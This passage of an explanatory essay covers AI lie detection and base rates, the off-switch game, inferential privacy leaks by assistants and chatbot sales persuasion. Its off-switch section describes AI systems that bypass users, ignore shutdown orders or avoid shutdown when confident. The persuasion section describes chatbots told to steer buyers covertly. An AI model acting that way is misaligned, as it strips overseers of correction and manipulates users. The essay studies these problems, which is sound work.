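"Ceiling" is a strong word for an average, since some models score above 90%. The review's literature search also ended in March 2025, so it leaves out the strongest current models. Still, the similar accuracy of such different methods is decent evidence that lies leave limited traces in words. Some of the highest scores also have a simpler explanation. A quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews whose genuine reviews came from travel websites and whose fake ones came from paid writers, so a model could separate the two groups by learning how paid writers write.

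Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested language models and multimodal models (which also take in sound or video) on these reviews and on two sets of videos. One set has 121 clips of people speaking in court, labelled according to the verdict. In the other, people in a laboratory described someone they liked or disliked, either honestly or while pretending to feel the opposite. This is the closest of the three datasets to lying about a desire.

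| System | Court clips | Likes and dislikes | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transcript and a few examples | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| Gemma 2, trained on transcripts | 75% | 67% | 90% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-Video, transcript and video, untrained | 64% | 50% | – |
| Older type of neural network, trained on words, sound and video | 83% | 60% | – |

Guessing would score about 50% in every column. The systems did worst on likes and dislikes, and Miah and colleagues suggest people in the laboratory could control their faces and voices because they knew in advance they would be lying. The court results look better, but courts make mistakes. The 121 clips also show only 56 speakers, so a trained system might partly be recognising people it has seen before.

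The models' explanations reveal some crude rules. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness when judging 16 speakers' statements about their likes and dislikes. It classified all 16 as liars, but 11 were telling the truth. One video model reported "minimal hand gestures" from a woman who was moving her hands in complex ways. It processes only a few frames of each video, so it can easily miss brief movements. Newer models may detect more, but a rule that treats vagueness as a sign of lying would still misjudge honest people who are vague because they are unsure what they want.

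Accuracy also tends to fall when the data are unfamiliar. In a 2025 competition, 21 teams trained systems on court and laboratory recordings and then had to detect lies in other settings. The winner was right 62.4% of the time, according to *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025). *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, in which the winner was right 71.4% of the time. This team turned measurements of facial movements into written descriptions and gave them to a language model. The runner-up was right 57.6% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.08, probably because it called nearly everyone honest.

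For text alone, Loconte and colleagues found a smaller average drop of 4.7 percentage points on new data. They also cite studies in which a model trained on lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions. An employer who buys a detector tested on hotel reviews therefore has little reason to trust its results on Ruth's plans.

### Why 80% accuracy is not enough

Suppose the employer tests 1,000 people, 50 of whom are lying, and the test is right 80% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers. It flags 40 of the 50 liars and 190 of the 950 honest people. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags, or about 17%, are lying.

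| Accuracy of the test | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of those flagged who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (roughly what people manage) | 27 | 437 | 6% |
| 74% (the average for software) | 37 | 247 | 13% |
| 80% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The problem is the base rate, which is how common lying is among the people tested. When honest people outnumber liars 19 to 1, even a test that rarely misjudges honest people can flag more of them than liars. The test would need to be 95% accurate for half the people it flagged to be lying. If half the people tested were lying, 80% of those flagged by the original test would be liars.

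Overall accuracy hides this. An employer who assumed everybody was honest would be right 95% of the time, more often than the test. Loconte and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When 90% of statements belonged to one category, the models' predicted accuracy was 83.6%, so always choosing the larger category would have been more accurate.

A test like this is more useful for clearing people. Of the 770 people it does not flag, 10 are lying, or 1.3%, compared with 5% of the whole group. The employer could also test the 230 flagged people again. If the two tests' errors were independent, the second test would flag 32 liars and 38 honest people, so 46% of those flagged twice would be lying. But an honest person who looked nervous the first time will probably look nervous again, in which case the second test would add much less.

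### Combining a person's word with a sensor

A builder usually wants to know the probability that Ruth wants to leave, and her answer is one piece of evidence about it. Suppose the prior probability is 30%. If she did want to leave, she would deny it 60% of the time, because she might lose her job for admitting it. If she didn't, she would deny it 95% of the time, with the remaining 5% covering jokes, misunderstandings and bad days. She denies it, so by Bayes' rule:

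P(wants to leave | denial) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 21%

We can now add a sensor that detects tension in her voice. It fires 70% of the time if she wants to leave and 30% of the time if she doesn't. If it fires, the same calculation, with 21% as the new prior, gives a 39% probability that she wants to leave.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
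| None yet | – | 30% |
| She says she doesn't want to leave | 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 | 21% |
| The sensor fires | 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 | 39% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if Ruth wants to leave than if she doesn't. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the estimate. If Ruth were so afraid of her manager that she would deny wanting to leave 95% of the time, whether or not she wanted to, her denial would keep the estimate at 30%. With the original figures, an admission would be far more informative than a denial. Its ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, which would raise the estimate from 30% to 77%.

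The 60% and the 95% are the least reliable inputs, because an employer rarely finds out how many people lied. If Ruth would deny wanting to leave 90% of the time when she did want to, instead of 60%, the final estimate would be 49%, not 39%. A builder should therefore try several plausible figures and report the range of estimates.

#### When the signals are not independent

The calculation assumes that the two signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether Ruth wants to leave, learning her answer doesn't change the probability that the sensor will fire. This assumption is doubtful for a sensor that listens to her while she answers.

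If lying makes people tense, the sensor will fire more often for people who want to leave but deny it. Suppose it fires for 90% of them and for 40% of those who admit it. It still fires for 70% of everyone who wants to leave, so its published accuracy would look the same. But after a denial, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, and the final estimate is 45%.

Dependence can also lower the estimate, if the people who lie are the ones good at staying calm. Suppose the sensor fires for 50% of the people who want to leave but deny it, and for everyone who admits wanting to leave. It still fires for 70% of all those who want to leave, but the final estimate is only 31%.

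Adding sensors can make the error much larger. If a second and a third sensor with the same accuracy also fire, treating them as independent raises the estimate from 39% to 60% and then to 77%. But if all three are reacting to the same bad night's sleep and always fire together, the estimate should stay at 39%, because the second and third readings add no new evidence.

To avoid this, a builder can take the people who denied wanting to leave and measure how often the sensor fires for those who later left and for those who stayed. Separate accuracy figures for the sensor and for people's answers aren't enough. Leaving is only a rough measure of wanting to leave, since people stay in jobs they dislike.

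### What to do when the estimate and the person disagree

Ruth has said that she doesn't want to leave, and the estimated probability that she does is 39%, so she is still more likely to be telling the truth. Even if the estimate were 90%, it would be a mistake to treat her as though she were leaving, because wanting to leave is different from intending to. She may want to go but have decided to stay, in which case her answer is misleading about her desire but a good guide to what she will do.

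Acting on what she says is therefore a sensible default, especially when she refuses something or the decision is hers. In this case, an employer who wrongly believes her loses only an employee who was free to leave anyway.

Asking again helps only if the new question can get a different answer. If Ruth is asked again whether she wants to leave, she will probably deny it for the same reason as before. She can answer "What would make your job better?" much more safely, and her answer is useful whether or not she wants to leave.

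Waiting works when better evidence will arrive soon and the delay does little harm, as when Ruth has a hotel room she can cancel for free. The assistant should not use the delay as an excuse to monitor her more closely.

Acting on the estimate against a person's word is the riskiest choice. It makes most sense when the action is small and easy to reverse, and when she has agreed to it in advance. For example, she might let her assistant hold a message for ten seconds if she seems to have picked the wrong recipient.

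### Correcting a mistake before the user notices it

Synchron's brain implant lets paralysed people select on-screen options by imagining moving a foot. The company has found an error signal that occurs just before unintended selections. This creates an unusual conflict, because the user has made a choice that the signal suggests she didn't mean, and she hasn't yet noticed anything wrong.

Synchron hasn't published the signal's accuracy, but as in lie detection, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when mistakes are rare. Suppose a user makes 1,000 selections, 50 of them mistaken, and the detector is right 80% of the time on both mistaken and intended selections. A system that reversed every flagged selection would fix 40 mistakes but overturn 190 correct choices. With the 10 mistakes it missed, the user would have 200 wrong results instead of 50. Automatic reversal with this detector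 would help only users who make mistakes in more than 20% of their selections. If there are more than two options, the signal also doesn't show which one the user meant.

It would be safer to pause and ask for confirmation when the signal appears. This would catch the same 40 mistakes, and she would still make the final decision, but it would also cause 190 unnecessary pauses. Users who type very slowly might accept more risk for more speed. In a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, said AI has added an "interesting dial" between agency and speed.

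Angle also wonders whether people will feel that such actions aren't their own, or will "begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". If the second happens, their approval afterwards is poor evidence that a correction was right. The worry is realistic, given the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected. A builder can get better evidence by giving users a target in advance, such as a particular letter to select, and counting how many corrections bring them closer to it. In everyday use, the system should show each correction and let the user undo it.

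### The off-switch game

A system that is better than its user at spotting her mistakes might seem to have no reason to let her overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine that tries to do what a person wants would leave her the final decision. The machine has three choices:

1. It can act immediately, bypassing her. The action is worth U to her, but the machine doesn't know U exactly.

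2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

3. It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches the machine off, for a value of 0.

If the person always makes the right choice, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting. She allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, and both results serve the machine's goal. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her.

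*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. Suppose Ruth's assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

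If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking immediately is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. The last column below adds the assumption that Ruth presses the wrong button 10% of the time.

| What the hotel might be worth to her | Book immediately | Ask, if she never makes a mistake | Ask, if she makes a mistake 10% of the time |
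|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 44.1 |

If there is a 10% chance that she presses the wrong button, the unsure assistant should still ask, but the two more confident ones do better by ignoring her. The same is true if she presses the right button but the assistant might misunderstand her, for example by hearing "yes" as "no". Neth uses mishearing to show that even a machine that values information may not defer to a person.

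Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

π is the probability that she allows the action, and E[π′] measures how much that probability rises, on average, as the action gets better for her. P(C) is the probability that she overrules what the machine thinks best. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. As σ² falls towards zero, the benefit disappears. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the loss remains.

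Sometimes this is the right result. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But it also means that the better a system estimates a person's desires, the less reason it has to listen to her. A lie detector may give it a further reason to discount what she says.

Builders can't fix this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need to balance uncertainty against usefulness. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a machine must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. In practice, the machine must be well calibrated. An assistant that is 99% sure of Ruth's wishes when it should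 be 70% sure will overrule her when it should ask.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only new source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore calls deference "hostage to the information architecture". This problem applies directly to a desire estimator, which is built to provide other sources, such as clicks, tone of voice and brain signals.

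AI safety researchers call an extreme version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can about what people want, their objections give it no new information. If it expects to reach that point, it may also have a reason to avoid shutdown now. This would matter less if the machine were sure to infer the right desires, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't guarantee that. The machine could therefore become certain of the wrong desires and disregard people's objections.

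A second difficulty arises when the machine knows something that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

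| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can judge only by her own system. With the old system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and with the new system it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, if the assistant asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code's worst outcome is −1. So the assistant bypasses her even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

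Telling her which code the assistant has solves this case, because she can then make every decision herself, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less. They also assume that asking carries no penalty, whereas even a small one would cancel the 0.5 that the hotel assistant gained.

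Neth objects that a machine might not value information. The argument for waiting assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to be especially careful about worst cases may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. It is also unclear whether today's AI systems follow such decision rules, so the game is better evidence about what a builder should aim for than about how a particular assistant will behave.

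The most practical objection is that the machine's picture of the person may be wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that when a person makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better for her than one that always obeys. But a robot whose model leaves out something she cares about obeys less than it should. If Ruth's assistant has no concept of privacy, it may treat her refusal to share her calendar as a slip and share it anyway. Adding irrelevant concerns to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many concerns rather than too few. They also suggest checking how the robot would respond to a person's first order. With one common type of estimator, it should almost always follow that order, so if it wouldn't, its model is probably missing something and it should obey.

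*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple bug can remove a system's reason to defer to a person. In its example, one system in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus. The faulty system is still unsure what the person wants, but the bug makes one harmful action look good under every possibility it considers, so it ignores an order to shut down. In half of these cases, the action's value to the person is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off without the system.

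When Carey adds a rule that the system must shut down when told to, whatever it believes, the human can get an average of 0.9. The rule fails if the faulty system can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey still argues that it is safer to rely on one small piece of code that people have verified than on a correct model of everything a person might want.

For Ruth's assistant, this means keeping the command to stop separate from the estimator. The builder can decide in advance who may give the command, and so exclude toddlers in cars. When someone who is allowed to give it says "stop", the assistant should stop without checking their tone of voice or estimating whether they mean it.

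## What else an estimator of desires can reveal

Even if Ruth's assistant inferred her desires perfectly and always stopped on command, it would learn things about her that its job doesn't require. To interpret her actions, for example, it has to estimate her beliefs as well as her desires. Doering and colleagues designed their neural network to compare each simulated pedestrian's long-term habits with his recent walks. If he had often visited a café and then stopped going, that was evidence he believed it had closed.

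Real people change their habits for more private reasons. A woman who stops going to the pub on Fridays may be pregnant, in debt, newly religious or recovering from alcoholism. An estimator that can infer the reason will better predict what she does next Friday, so a builder who trains it only to predict accurately also trains it to infer such facts.

An estimator also collects other facts by accident. Ruth's holiday searches show roughly what she can afford. Her calendar may contain a clinic appointment, a political meeting or an interview with a competitor. An assistant that takes screenshots to work out whether she wants help will also capture the dating app she opens at lunch.

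### Leaks that need no stolen file

An inferential privacy leak happens when someone works out a private fact from data that doesn't state it, whereas in an ordinary data leak they obtain a record that does, such as a medical file. Encrypting Ruth's medical file won't stop anyone from inferring an illness from her shopping.

Suppose she is going to a conference, and her assistant asks the organiser for a kosher meal and a free Friday evening. The message doesn't mention religion, but kosher food meets Jewish dietary law and the Jewish Sabbath begins at sundown on Friday. In this invented example, 2% of attendees are observant Jews, of whom 80% would ask for the meal and 90% for the free evening. Among everyone else, 0.5% would ask for the meal and 30% for the free evening, mostly to get home.

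| What the organiser sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she is an observant Jew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither request | – | About 2% |
| The free evening only | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | 6% |
| The meal only | 0.80 / 0.005 = 160 | 77% |
| Both | 3 × 160 = 480 | 91% |

The last row assumes that the two requests are independent once we know her religion. The free evening reveals almost nothing by itself, so someone checking the message for secrets would probably leave it in. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists kosher meals and a return before sundown on Friday among the cues that AI assistants put in messages they wrote for their users.

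### Personal facts in ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of how well language models make such inferences. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each person, including location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess agreed with human readers 85.5% of the time, with agreement ranging from 98% for sex to 62.5% for income. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commuter lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

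After a commercial tool deleted every place, name, date and number it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

The 85.5% may not hold for most people, because the researchers chose forums where people tend to reveal such facts and scored only the 1,066 facts, out of a possible 4,160, that human readers felt fairly sure of. They also checked GPT-4's answers against those readers' conclusions, which may have been wrong. Probably more important, the models worked about 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than people, so it became practical to profile people whom nobody would have paid a detective to investigate.

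*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that, in a test with 200 examples, a language model could infer about 55% of the user attributes tested from only a single question to an assistant.

### Messages an assistant sends for its user

Assistants also write to other people on their users' behalf. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested what recipients could learn about the users from these messages. They gave five current models memories about invented people. Three of the 30 statements in each memory came from records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The model then answered a routine message about a hotel, a flight or a dinner. Another language model read only the reply and guessed private facts about the person it was written for.

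The researchers counted a correct guess as a leak only if the task could be done without revealing the fact. They also subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the same fact when the assistant's memory didn't contain it. Each cell below gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies named the fact, then the share in which the guesser's first guess was right.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to overshare |
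|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% / 36% | 0% / 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5% / 24% | 1% / 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% / 17% | 0% / 13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34% / 54% | 3% / 24% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55% / 60% | 15% / 33% |

When told not to overshare, most of the models almost never named the fact, but they still included many of the clues. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer made little difference to the clues. Removing the name of the condition from its memory also made little difference, because the remaining details, such as a list of insulin supplies, were enough to indicate the condition.

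In one case, a coordinator asked whether a woman with type 1 diabetes had any requests for her hotel. GPT-6.1 Sol asked for a refrigerator "suitable for storing insulin", and the guesser's first guess was diabetes. Asking whether the room had a refrigerator would have met the same need without giving the reason.

This example also shows a weakness in the comparison. The test for naming a fact used a word list, and the list for diabetes didn't include "insulin", so some of the inferential leaks were close to plain statements that a better list would have caught. The figures also overstate the risk from one ordinary message. A case counted if any of five replies gave the fact away, and the guesser was told to look for secrets, whereas a busy hotel coordinator may not think about why someone wants a refrigerator.

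### Choices that expose the assistant's picture of its user

A personalized assistant can reveal things about its user without stating them, because its choices reflect what it knows about her. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) examines how much an outsider can learn about a user by making ordinary requests to her assistant, without access to its memory or her account. In one case, the assistant answered a request for lesser-known places in Iceland with a list of spots suited to photography, which revealed that the user liked travel photography.

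Across four collections of test tasks and three memory systems, the inferred statements matched the hidden information with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier method. A single reply revealed almost nothing, and most of the exposure came from observing the assistant across several tasks. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, the score was 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the best earlier method. That test used only 20 facts per service, all from invented histories and all known to have been kept by the service.

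Hiding the stored records is therefore not enough if the assistant keeps acting on them. Filtering individual replies left much of the information recoverable. A stricter defence that took account of earlier requests reduced the exposure but made the assistant less useful. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the personalised choices that make the assistant useful also reveal what is in the records.

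### What voices and brain signals reveal

An assistant that listens for reluctance in Ruth's voice also receives evidence of her age, accent and health. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, asked 13 audio models about speakers in 22,064 real recordings, many of them from public lectures. On average, the nine models they classed as open identified gender correctly 93% of the time, but health only 43% of the time, income 26% and education 15%.

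One model scored 61% on income and 58% on education but only 8% on social class, so it may partly have been repeating answers that were common in the data rather than inferring these traits from the audio. Most of the open models almost never refused to guess, whereas GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight.

EEG recorded for one purpose can also reveal other things about a person. Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, used recordings of 36 people, collected to distinguish mental arithmetic from rest. A classifier told the two states apart with 79% accuracy, averaged across both. Using the same 17 measurements per recording window, other classifiers identified the person's gender with 86% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), their age group with 79% (33%) and the individual with 69% (3%).

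The result for age is fragile, because it fell to chance when the researchers divided the data differently. Individuals remained easy to recognise. The researchers then trained a network to keep the information needed for the arithmetic task and discard the rest. Accuracy on the task stayed at 78%, while accuracy at identifying individuals fell to 21%, which is an improvement but still well above chance.

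Consumer EEG headsets may reveal information about the people a wearer listens to, as well as about the wearer. *BrainPhone* (2026) reports that EEG from 20 headset wearers identified the wearer 91% of the time while they were speaking and 83% of the time while they were listening. It also revealed the gender of the person they were listening to 93% of the time, although the study used only ten voices.

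Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, studied the compressed descriptions of EEG that large brain-signal models produce and that companies might share in place of the recordings. A decoder could still use these descriptions to recover frequency patterns in the brain activity of people it had never seen, and none of the defences tested removed this information while keeping the descriptions useful. Tai does not claim that anyone could use them to diagnose an illness or identify a stranger, and none of the research described here amounts to reading a diagnosis or a political opinion from a headset.

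### How well people foresee it

People could protect their privacy by watching what they write if they knew which details revealed facts about them. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft et al., 2025) surveyed 240 American adults, showing them short texts from each of which a language model could infer one fact about the writer. Participants recognised that the fact could be inferred 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

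The researchers then told them what the model could infer and asked them to reword the text to prevent it. Only 28% of their versions prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's and at most 24% of those produced by a tool designed to remove names and other explicit identifiers.

Most people paraphrased, which often left the clue intact. According to one text, people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job correctly. ChatGPT's rewrite removed the mention of driving. Making a detail vaguer worked better than paraphrasing, as when someone replaced "MBA" with "my degree".

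The texts were invented and described other people, so participants may have tried less hard than they would have with their own secrets. But they knew that each text revealed something, and nobody tells Ruth that when she types a question at work. Users' self-censorship is therefore a poor safeguard.

### Which inferences people accept

Many people don't mind such inferences when they see them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026) adapted the method behind the desktop assistant Gumbo to 18 people's ChatGPT histories. Each person rated about 12 inferences about themselves, half that they had picked and half that the system had marked as most sensitive. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more curiosity than distress.

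Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected that anyone could draw it from her chats.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for the person. People were more protective of inferences about their relationships than about their interests.

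The sample was small, young and used to AI, and people who would hate this sort of analysis were unlikely to volunteer their chat histories for it. The overall comfort ratings are therefore probably too high. The difference in comfort between recipients is more convincing, because the same people rated the same inferences for each recipient.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, explains why the recipient matters so much. It defines privacy by the norms of each social setting rather than by dividing information into private and public. These norms govern who may pass on what, about whom, to whom and on what terms, and a flow of information that violates them is a breach of privacy. Ruth's doctor may tell a specialist about her diabetes, but the specialist would breach her privacy by telling her employer.

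The theory fits the conference example well. A caterer needs to know that someone wants a kosher meal, but Ruth's manager doesn't, and neither needs to know why she is free on Friday. The theory also explains a common complaint in Monteiro and colleagues' interviews, that the system had used information for a purpose the person hadn't intended. One participant had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business", and the system recorded an interest in acting.

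The theory is harder to apply to inferred facts than to disclosed ones, because Ruth never shared the inferred facts in any setting. If an assistant infers an illness from her food orders, someone has to decide whether to apply the norms for food orders or those for medical information. The medical norms seem better, since the harm comes from what the recipient learns. But to apply them, a builder has to check what someone could infer from a message, as well as where its contents came from.

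Norms can also be unsettled or bad. Few people have firm expectations about what an assistant may tell an airline's assistant, and in some workplaces it is normal for managers to know far too much. We can use contextual integrity to identify when something departs from existing norms, but we need a further argument to decide whether those norms deserve respect.

### When the inference is wrong

A false inference can do as much damage as a true one, even though it exposes no secret. Huang and colleagues list non-alcoholic drinks as a cue for both pregnancy and Islam, but Ruth may ask for one because she dislikes wine. Suppose 3% of the women at a conference are pregnant, 90% of them ask for alcohol-free drinks, and 15% of the other women do too. Then only 16% of the women who ask are pregnant. A manager who assumes Ruth is pregnant might give a project to somebody else, and she would never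 learn why.

She would also find it hard to correct the mistake. Nobody has accused her of anything, and to deny it she would have to discuss her health with her manager. If the inference were about her religion or sexuality, she might have to reveal the truth to correct the error.

Wrong guesses are common in the studies above. For example, the open audio models in *HearSay Benchmark* refused only 5% of the questions about education but answered just 15% correctly. Privacy tests usually count only correct guesses, so a model that wrongly told everyone Ruth was diabetic would score well on these tests.

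Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study judged 22 of the 215 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 accurate but uncomfortable. When one participant pasted in a job description, the system treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It recorded another participant's one-time request as a habit. A system could avoid some of these mistakes by showing users the evidence for each inference and letting them reject the inference before the system uses it.

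### The reply that an assistant has to infer something

Builders can fairly reply that an assistant that inferred nothing would be useless, because it couldn't tell which file Ruth meant or when to leave her alone. Users seem to agree, since they were generally more comfortable with the inferences they found more useful (a correlation of 0.61).

This justifies the inferences that a task needs, but many of the leaks were unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues told the assistants not to overshare, the share of replies that met every essential requirement fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, while correct guesses about sensitive facts fell much further. The loss of helpfulness may be somewhat larger, because the measure ignored optional help, such as a refrigerator that a traveller with diabetes might like but can manage without.

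How long the assistant keeps an inference matters too. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 26 people who build AI products worked on designs for assistants that respond to passing states, such as hesitation or frustration, instead of relying on fixed profiles. Inferences about passing states are easier to discard, and some of Monteiro's participants wanted an assistant to discard anything relevant to only one chat. But detecting these states can require closer monitoring. Earlier research reviewed by Wang and colleagues found that people were uneasy about home cameras even when told the cameras stored no images. Some preferred an AI to use their emails, texts or medical records, which would probably reveal far more than the cameras.

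Asking for consent is therefore useful only if people understand what they are consenting to. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant should explain the risk and get approval before sending a message that could reveal something sensitive. Ruth's message looks harmless, so asking "May I send this?" wouldn't alert her to the risk. The assistant could instead say, "The organiser could guess your religion from this. Shall I leave out the reason for Friday?" But if it asked that about every message, she would soon start approving them unread.

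## Manipulation and coercion, and the dispute over building such systems

Manipulation means using knowledge of a person's desires to steer them, as when a travel company offers Ruth a holiday at the moment she feels most tired. Coercion means forcing a person to have their desires read, as when Ruth's employer makes her wear a headset. Researchers have run experiments on manipulation but not on coercion, so the argument about coercion depends on history and on guesses about who would use the devices.

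### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of the University of Cambridge, use the name "intention economy" for a market in forecasts of what people will want. Advertisers, who already pay to show people messages, could also bid in this market to influence choices those people haven't made yet. *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (Conversable Economist, 2025) quotes an example in which an assistant reminds its user that he felt overworked and offers to book a film ticket they had talked about.

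According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Chaudhary and Penn draw their evidence from research papers and from what companies have said or released. In 2023 OpenAI asked for data that expresses human intention, in any language and on any topic. Meta released a dataset for recognising intent in 2021, and Apple's 2024 app developer tools include ways to predict what someone might do next. Nvidia's chief executive has talked about using language models to work out intention and desire.

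This evidence shows that companies are interested in inferring intentions, but not that a market in intentions exists. A company that only wanted its assistant to be useful could have done all of these things. Chaudhary and Penn predict that forecasts will be sold in real time, before people have made up their minds, and that the buyers could include political organisations, but they call the intention economy "more aspiration than reality". Conversable Economist only partly accepts that it would be new, since Vance Packard described in 1957 how businesses manipulate desires. One difference is that a single system could take in a person's stated wish, forecast their choice and write the offer.

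### Steering a purchase

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well a chatbot can sell sponsored products. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column below shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

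| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made so little difference that the difference could be due to chance. The chatbots sold the sponsored book most often in conversations where they raised doubts about the other books, described those books flatly, or presented the sponsored book as a match for the reader's tastes. But the chatbots chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove the tactics caused the sales.

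Afterwards, people could swap their book for a dollar. Those a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else, and only about five percentage points fewer did so after learning about the sponsorship. Many of them seem to have come to want the book, at least mildly. This is a problem for an estimator, which would record the sponsor's choice as the reader's preference. But the stakes are low with a free e-book, and people might resist more when choosing a week's holiday.

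### Whether knowing the person helps

Experiments that vary how much a persuader knows have produced conflicting results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, succeeded 64.4% of the time, and also reports an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. The two figures are probably the same finding, since 64.4 / 35.6 = 1.81. The experiment compared GPT-4 with a human who had no personal information, so the result mixes the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4.

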